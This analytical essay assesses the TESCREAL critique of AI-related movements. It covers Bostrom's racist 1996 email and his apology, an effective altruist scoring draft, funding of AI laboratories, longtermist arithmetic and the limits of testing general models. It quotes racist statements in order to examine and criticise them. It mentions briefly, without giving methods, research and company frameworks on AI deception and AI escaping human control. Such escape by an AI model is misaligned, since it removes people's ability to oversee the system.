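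#### Habryka: where are the cosmists?

Oliver Habryka revived LessWrong in 2017 and runs Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley where Rationalists and effective altruists hold conferences. In *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka* (2024), an episode of Eneasz Brodski's podcast, he says that he has worked in this world for about ten years and has never met any of the cosmists he is supposedly plotting with. Brennan thinks cosmism is nearly a synonym for Extropianism.

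Torres could answer that a movement can belong in the acronym for its ideas, even if it no longer has any members. The article keeps Extropianism, which is mostly defunct, because of what it passed on to the other movements. But if cosmism only repeats ideas that Extropians already had, including it makes the bundle look larger without adding any new ones.

In the same conversation, Habryka concedes that there is "a very large extended ecosystem" here and that the term tries to solve a real problem. His own name for it is the extended Rationalist, effective altruist, AI safety and existential risk ecosystem, which he calls a mouthful. He rejects "TESCREAL" because he thinks it was coined to ridicule people. He also says that members of these groups feel slighted when someone treats them as hangers-on of another group, which suggests that the differences matter to them.

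#### What a survey would have to measure

Neither Torres nor Brennan cites a survey that asks the same people about all seven movements. The research group Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists about which causes they favour, and global poverty has stayed among the highest rated. This supports Brennan's view that the malaria donor is not a rare exception, but it does not show how many of those who care about poverty also hold transhumanist beliefs.

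A good survey would also have to report what share of each group belongs to the other. Suppose there were 10,000 effective altruists and 1,000 transhumanists, with 500 people who were both. Half of the transhumanists would be effective altruists, but only 5 per cent of the effective altruists would be transhumanists. In this example, Torres, who starts from transhumanism, would see one community, Brennan, who starts from effective altruism, would see two, and both would be describing the people around them accurately.

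### Bostrom's email and his apology

Bostrom sent his email to the Extropians' list in 1996, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. His example was a sentence saying that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he added "I like that sentence and think it is true", according to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023). Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes him as going on to say that he had begun to think he would not get far by talking like that, because most people would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He used the slur to show what he imagined other people would hear, but he stated the claim about intelligence as his own belief, which makes it the more important evidence.

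Bostrom published his apology on 9 January 2023, after he learned that someone was searching the list's archive. He says he apologised within 24 hours in 1996, that he completely repudiates the email, and that it did not represent his views even then. He calls it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He says the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups is outside his expertise, and he leaves it to others.

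Torres, who found the email, says that Bostrom apologised for the slur but did not take back the claim about race and intelligence. This is partly right. Bostrom rejected the whole email, including the claim, but he did not say that the claim was false, and he left open whether a genetic version of it is true. It is also hard to believe that the claim did not reflect his views at the time, since he said he thought it was true.

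Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 it told Bostrom in a letter that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that his apology was sincere. He quotes the letter below the apology. The finding concerns his character and present views, and doesn't change the fact that the email was racist.

Effective altruists disagreed publicly about Bostrom's old email and his apology for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words within days. *I support Bostrom*, a post on the movement's online forum, argued that nobody should judge him by an email he had sent as a student, and one sympathetic reader replied that the apology was poor enough to cast doubt on his judgement. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* described debates about race and IQ as so distressing that its writer did not plan to join in. Effective altruists would hardly have had this argument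 if they had all shared Bostrom's attitude, though some clearly thought the matter less serious than others did.

Bostrom also says in the apology that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours wide parental choice about embryos, including some choices that count as enhancement. This makes him a liberal eugenicist in Gebru and Torres's sense, and he is fairly open about it. This position does not show that he thinks some people are worth less than others.

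### "Dysgenic pressures"

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) lists "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks. The word is an old eugenic term for the fear that people with undesirable traits will have more children than everyone else. Bostrom writes that advanced civilisation may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people who achieve more intellectually seem to have fewer children. Over a long time, he writes, we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

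Critics usually stop there, but Bostrom goes on to more or less dismiss the risk. He says that IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, that genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes linked to intelligence, and that natural evolution is too slow to matter before other developments make the question moot. Torres presents the passage as an example of leading TESCREALists who have "explicitly worried" about this risk, which is misleading without Bostrom's reasons for dismissing it.

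The full passage still partly supports Torres. Bostrom listed one of the first eugenicists' main fears as a possibility, and one of his reasons for not worrying about it was that parents would be able to select their children's genes. Such selection is close to what Gebru and Torres mean by a second wave of eugenics. But Bostrom does not mention race in the passage or propose stopping anyone from having children.

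### The scoring system and Charles Murray

The evidence about effective altruism comes partly from Carla Cremer, the former member who described the scoring system in Vox. In 2019 someone leaked her a document circulating at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It described a measure called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), which staff would use to score attendees at the movement's conferences. They planned to share the list of scores with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Besides the penalty for an IQ below 120, the measure included low scores for people who worked on global poverty or climate change, and the highest scores for those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations.

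Cremer says that the document was clearly a draft, and one of its tables was headed "crappy uncalibrated talent table". Truthdig mentions that leaders were testing the system but not that it was a draft. The scores measured how useful a person might be to the movement, much as employers assess applicants, and had nothing to do with who should have children. Even so, deducting points for an average IQ is a crude way to rank people, and it suggests that some of the staff thought intelligence mattered more than almost anything else. The draft is also relevant to whether the movements belong together. Some of the staff were already ranking people by longtermist priorities, so the malaria donor would have scored low in her own movement.

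Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein argued in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that intelligence strongly affects success in American life, and that genes probably explain part of the difference in average IQ between racial groups. A writer may cite the book for the first claim without accepting the second, so each approving citation needs checking. For example, a commenter in the forum thread *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* says that an American Psychological Association committee affirmed most of the book's key claims and left the causes of group differences open. The committee also said in its 1996 report that there was no direct support for a genetic explanation of the gap between Black and white Americans. The comment shows that Murray has defenders on the forum, but it is not evidence about the movement's leaders.

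More recent evidence comes from a June 2024 Guardian report that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" was at a conference at Lighthaven and that several speakers there had racist or misogynistic connections.

### What can quotations show without a comparison?

On the DAIR website, Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". A collection of quotations cannot establish that, because it doesn't show how many people hold these attitudes. If only 1 per cent of a movement with 10,000 members held racist views, that would still be 100 people, and a patient critic with access to decades of mailing lists would find plenty of quotations from them.

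To show that the seven movements are worse than the communities around them, someone would have to compare their members with similar outsiders, such as other philosophers, software engineers, or users of unmoderated mailing lists in the 1990s. A researcher could draw random posts from the Extropians' list and several other lists of the same period, remove the names, and ask readers to rate the posts without knowing which list each came from. The Extropians may have been unusually willing to discuss race and intelligence, or readers may only have searched their archive more thoroughly than those of other lists.

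Some of Gebru and Torres's claims do not need such a comparison. Leaders' views matter even if those views are rare, because leaders choose whom to hire, fund and invite. The draft scoring system and the conference are better evidence here than an email Bostrom wrote as a student, because they are much more recent and concern what organisations considered doing or did.

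## Goertzel, DeepMind and OpenAI: do these ideas drive the pursuit of AGI?

Gebru and Torres say that the seven movements' ideas are a large part of why companies are trying to build AGI. Showing this requires evidence that founders and funders held the ideas and acted on them, and that other people were unlikely to have done much the same for other reasons. The evidence is fairly good for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but much weaker for the far larger investments that followed.

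### Goertzel and the word "AGI"

Gebru mainly has Ben Goertzel in mind when she speaks of a direct link between eugenics and AGI. She said at the Truthdig event that she had never needed to think about him much because he had not been influential in her part of the field. For the paper, she read *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, which she calls the first book on AGI, and then Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*. She concluded that he wants AGI because he wants to create posthumans that are not even human. The book's term for the goal is "transhuman AGI".

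She seems to be right about Goertzel. He and Pennachin define AGI as a program that can solve complex problems in many domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", as Globaia quotes them. Software doesn't need worries or feelings to automate office work. The manifesto cannot have inspired the book, which came out three years earlier, but it does confirm what Goertzel hoped for.

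Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" but did not invent it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to him. Another AI developer, Peter Voss, says he helped coin it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He used it for systems that could rival the human brain and replace people in industry or war, and he was worried about an arms race.

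It is harder to show that people who adopted Goertzel's vocabulary also adopted his reasons for pursuing AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention posthumans, and an employer could want such a system without having heard of cosmism. The most direct personal connection is Legg, who worked for Goertzel at a start-up called Webmind around 2000.

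### Who paid for the laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis won Peter Thiel's backing at Thiel's house in California after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested early. Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on a technology he thought could be dangerous, not for the return. Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

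Sam Altman has given the most direct testimony about the movements' influence. He wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about AGI, but he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

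Most of the sums below come from Globaia, which takes them from the 2024 paper. The 2019 investment and the Amazon figure come from the companies' announcements.

| Year | Recipient | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI | Musk, Altman, Thiel and others | $1 billion pledged |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2021–22 | Anthropic | Mostly Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | $704 million |
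| 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $10 billion (reported) |
| 2023–24 | Anthropic | Amazon | $8 billion |

OpenAI's early backers gave far less than the $1 billion they pledged. OpenAI stated in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Those who pledged in 2015 also included Amazon Web Services and the Indian company Infosys, neither of which has any obvious connection with the seven movements. But the smaller total makes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant more important, since it was more than a fifth of the money raised. Funders connected with the movements provided an even larger share at Anthropic, where Bankman-Fried's companies alone put in $500 million, about 71 per cent of the first $704 million.

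Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI, Musk's AI company. Globaia's list of payments puts this money under xAI, which makes the link between Open Philanthropy and xAI look much stronger than it is.

In 2010 DeepMind had no product, and few ordinary investors would have funded research on AGI. People in or near the TESCREAL bundle did, and some of them said they had reasons other than profit. Without them the company would probably have started later or smaller. By 2019 this was no longer a good explanation of where the money came from.

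### How fear becomes a reason to build

Torres also blames the race on people who think AGI could kill everyone, arguing that they share a goal with the people who expect it to bring paradise. When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky said, in a reply that Truthdig quotes, that enough people should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Andreessen, who wants AI as soon as possible, also lists interstellar travel among its benefits.

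But a shared goal does not explain why one person founds a company while another campaigns to shut such companies down. Suppose a founder thinks that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if a careless rival builds it, and a 10 per cent chance if she does. If the rival is certain to go ahead and she can build it first, founding a company halves the danger. If nobody else is going to build AGI, founding the company raises the danger from nothing to 10 per cent. Her decision depends on whether she believes the rival will build AGI, and her hopes for the far future could be the same either way.

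OpenAI's founders appear to have reasoned this way. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Gebru describes the same pattern as a cycle in which Google bought DeepMind, worried people started OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff then left to start Anthropic. Her history is sound, and it suggests that distrust between companies did as much as any vision of utopia to increase the number of laboratories.

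### The longtermist arithmetic

Longtermists can give a reason for working on AI that seems to outweigh every other. Take Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future lives, and suppose that some project would cut the probability of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, or one part in a hundred billion billion. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of lives the project adds:

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁸

About 8 × 10⁹ people are alive today. The project therefore counts for about 10²⁸ times as much as saving all of them.

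Bostrom has published a similar calculation, which Truthdig quotes. He gives a 1 per cent chance to a future of 10⁵² lives and says that cutting existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His numbers give 10³⁰. An error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, which is a reason to be suspicious of the method.

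One objection is that a merely possible person does not have the same claim on us as a living one. A more practical objection is that nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by that amount. If the project raises the risk, the same multiplication makes it a catastrophe.

Longtermist arithmetic is also a poor reason to hurry. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, by this reasoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A consistent longtermist should therefore be willing to wait a very long time for a safer AGI. The arithmetic supports a race only if one also assumes that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

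Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on such tiny probabilities. People who have changed careers because of AI generally expect AGI within decades and think the danger is substantial. Philosophers in these movements call the argument from tiny probabilities "Pascal's mugging" and treat it as a paradox to solve. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people, which they would not do if they took that argument literally.

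This is a good reply about most people's motives. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can justify a great deal of work to reduce that risk without counting future people. Cutting the chance by one percentage point would save 80 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. But effective altruists sometimes used the argument from tiny probabilities to persuade others. The acquaintance who told Gebru about Thiel's conference speech said that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence should take priority, because there would be so many people in the future.

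### Profit, rival states and an older scientific aim

Torres's view that the TESCREAL bundle matters as much as profit is hard to believe for the period since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Investors put more than $100 billion into AI companies in 2024 alone, over a hundred times the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Most of them would still have had a reason to invest without any interest in the far future.

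Governments also have their own reasons to pursue AGI. The US government sees AI as a contest with China, and President Trump publicly backed a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which alarmed American investors that month, also says it aims to build AGI. Its founders did not come from the Extropians' mailing list or Oxford. They may have picked up the goal from OpenAI, and so been indirectly influenced to some extent by the TESCREAL bundle. But national competition would help keep such companies going whatever their founders believed.

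The remaining rival explanation is that computer scientists always wanted AGI. Seth Lazar's objection that the TESCREAL argument leaves out strands of AI's history applies here. In 1955, more than thirty years before Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the workshop that launched the field. They hoped for machines capable of the most advanced human thought. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which opposes the goal, also traces it to McCarthy's proposal.

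Legg belongs to this strand as well as to Goertzel's. Before DeepMind he studied under Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had extended a mathematical theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in McCarthy's workshop. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores highly if it does well in many different environments. This definition does not refer to human beings or their descendants, though one can object that it is an odd idea of intelligence.

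The scientific explanation is also incomplete. Rapaport points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that most AI research since the field began has been on narrow systems that each do one task. General intelligence was an old ambition, but few people had been willing to build a company around it. The movements most likely helped revive it around 2010 by giving it money and urgency.

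The technology did not come from the TESCREAL ideas. Gebru herself says that deep learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not part of the TESCREAL bundle, and that their field merged with it through DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres remembers longtermists struggling to interest the two men in superintelligence. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers who tested it in 2017 mainly on translation, the kind of well-defined task that Gebru would like researchers to work on.

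Gebru could answer that the older aim also had eugenicist undertones. She told the Truthdig audience that AI has always had them, and that other writers have traced them back to McCarthy. That may be true, but it would be a different argument, because it would link eugenics to AI through American computer science in the 1950s and would not need the seven movements.

### What AI executives write

If ideas drive the race to AGI, we might expect to find them in what its leaders publish. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for a related belief, an excessive trust that technology is the best way to solve social problems. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors and analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by the seven who had written most on the subject. They include Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

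He marked each sentence that expressed or contradicted the belief, gave the more central ideas double weight, and adjusted for length. A text's "adherence" is its score for the belief minus its score against.

Most of the texts leaned moderately towards the belief, but they varied widely. Ten of the 14 described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged risks but then managed or explained away the concern, often by proposing more technology. Five of the seven authors adhered to the belief more strongly over time, and the most extreme texts in both directions appeared after ChatGPT's release.

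These results are weak evidence about cause. Pérez-Urbina measured confidence in technology, which a person can have without being a transhumanist or a longtermist, and he says that an author's two texts may differ because they had different audiences. Musk and Hassabis are missing because neither had published a suitable text. If anything, the timing counts slightly against Gebru and Torres, because executives driven by long-held convictions would have been as enthusiastic before ChatGPT as after it. Pérez-Urbina suggests that their enthusiasm grew because the technology improved, more money was involved and competition with China intensified.

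### The lineage as an explanation for what safety research omits

Other researchers have begun to use the argument as a premise. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites it to explain why AI safety research pays so little attention to racism against Black people. The paper traces this neglect to the field's intellectual roots in a tradition that ranked human beings. It also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity as a whole.

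Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers and overtook AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that these counts are low partly because the definitions class most work on social bias as ethics, so Silva also examined the wording of 254 papers about race, whatever their category. Only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

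The omission is real, at least in abstracts, but Silva does not test whether eugenics explains it. A division of labour between two groups of researchers, or a habit of publishing whatever is easy to measure, could produce the same numbers. If papers on ordinary machine learning also rarely mention race, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to the safety movement. Silva coded race only in the safety and ethics papers, so this comparison is not available.

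Another of Silva's results is some evidence against the idea that visions of the apocalypse directly set the research agenda. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Far more were about how models work internally and how to train or attack them, although some of those researchers may have had a catastrophe in mind.

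### Can anyone test a system with no defined use?

Gebru and Torres's engineering claim, as Jaiswal reports it, is that nobody can properly test what a system is fit for when it is meant to do everything. This differs from the claim that such systems do not work, though their example of Galactica makes the two easy to confuse. Meta advertised this language model in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, then withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it about crushed glass. Galactica worked badly, but the public found its faults within three days, so the example does not show that nobody could have tested it.

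The general claim that these systems "do not work" has become hard to defend. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, translate and prove new theorems. The claim about testing does not depend on the systems failing, and may matter more as people trust them with more tasks.

Developers could test an app that identifies one disease of cassava plants on 3,000 photographs from the farms that will use it. If the app gets them all right, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This follows from a standard statistical rule, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* when *n* random trials produce no failures. The rule applies only if the test photographs resemble the ones farmers will take. For a chatbot that people use for legal advice, homework and loneliness, nobody has a list of future uses from which to draw a fair sample, and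 we can learn very little about how it will respond to someone in a crisis from 3,000 good answers about contracts.

Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem in an extreme form. It requires a score in every computable environment, and no program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the result exactly.

AI companies deal with this by testing for particular dangers. As Silva describes, the leading developers publish frameworks setting out what they will do if a model becomes able to give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it might escape human control. These tests partly answer Gebru and Torres, because a tester can look for one specified danger without knowing every use of the model. But a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may not have asked in the right way. The frameworks also cover only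 the dangers the companies chose. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do address discriminatory harm.

Published research does not fill the gap. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's sample used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 per cent audited such a system. These figures understate the amount of testing, because companies do much of theirs outside academic conferences.

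The claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can usefully test a general model. A hospital that wants one only to summarise discharge letters can test it on those letters, much as the cassava developers would. But no set of tests can show that a model is safe for every possible use, and the claim is right if that is what it means.

This argument does not depend on Julian Huxley, because the chatbot's developers would have no fair sample to test even if he had no influence on the Extropians. Someone could also accept Gebru and Torres's whole history of eugenics and still believe that AI companies test their products well enough. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* similarly recommends that researchers set themselves specific goals, but it bases this on what makes a research goal legitimate and who gets to choose it.
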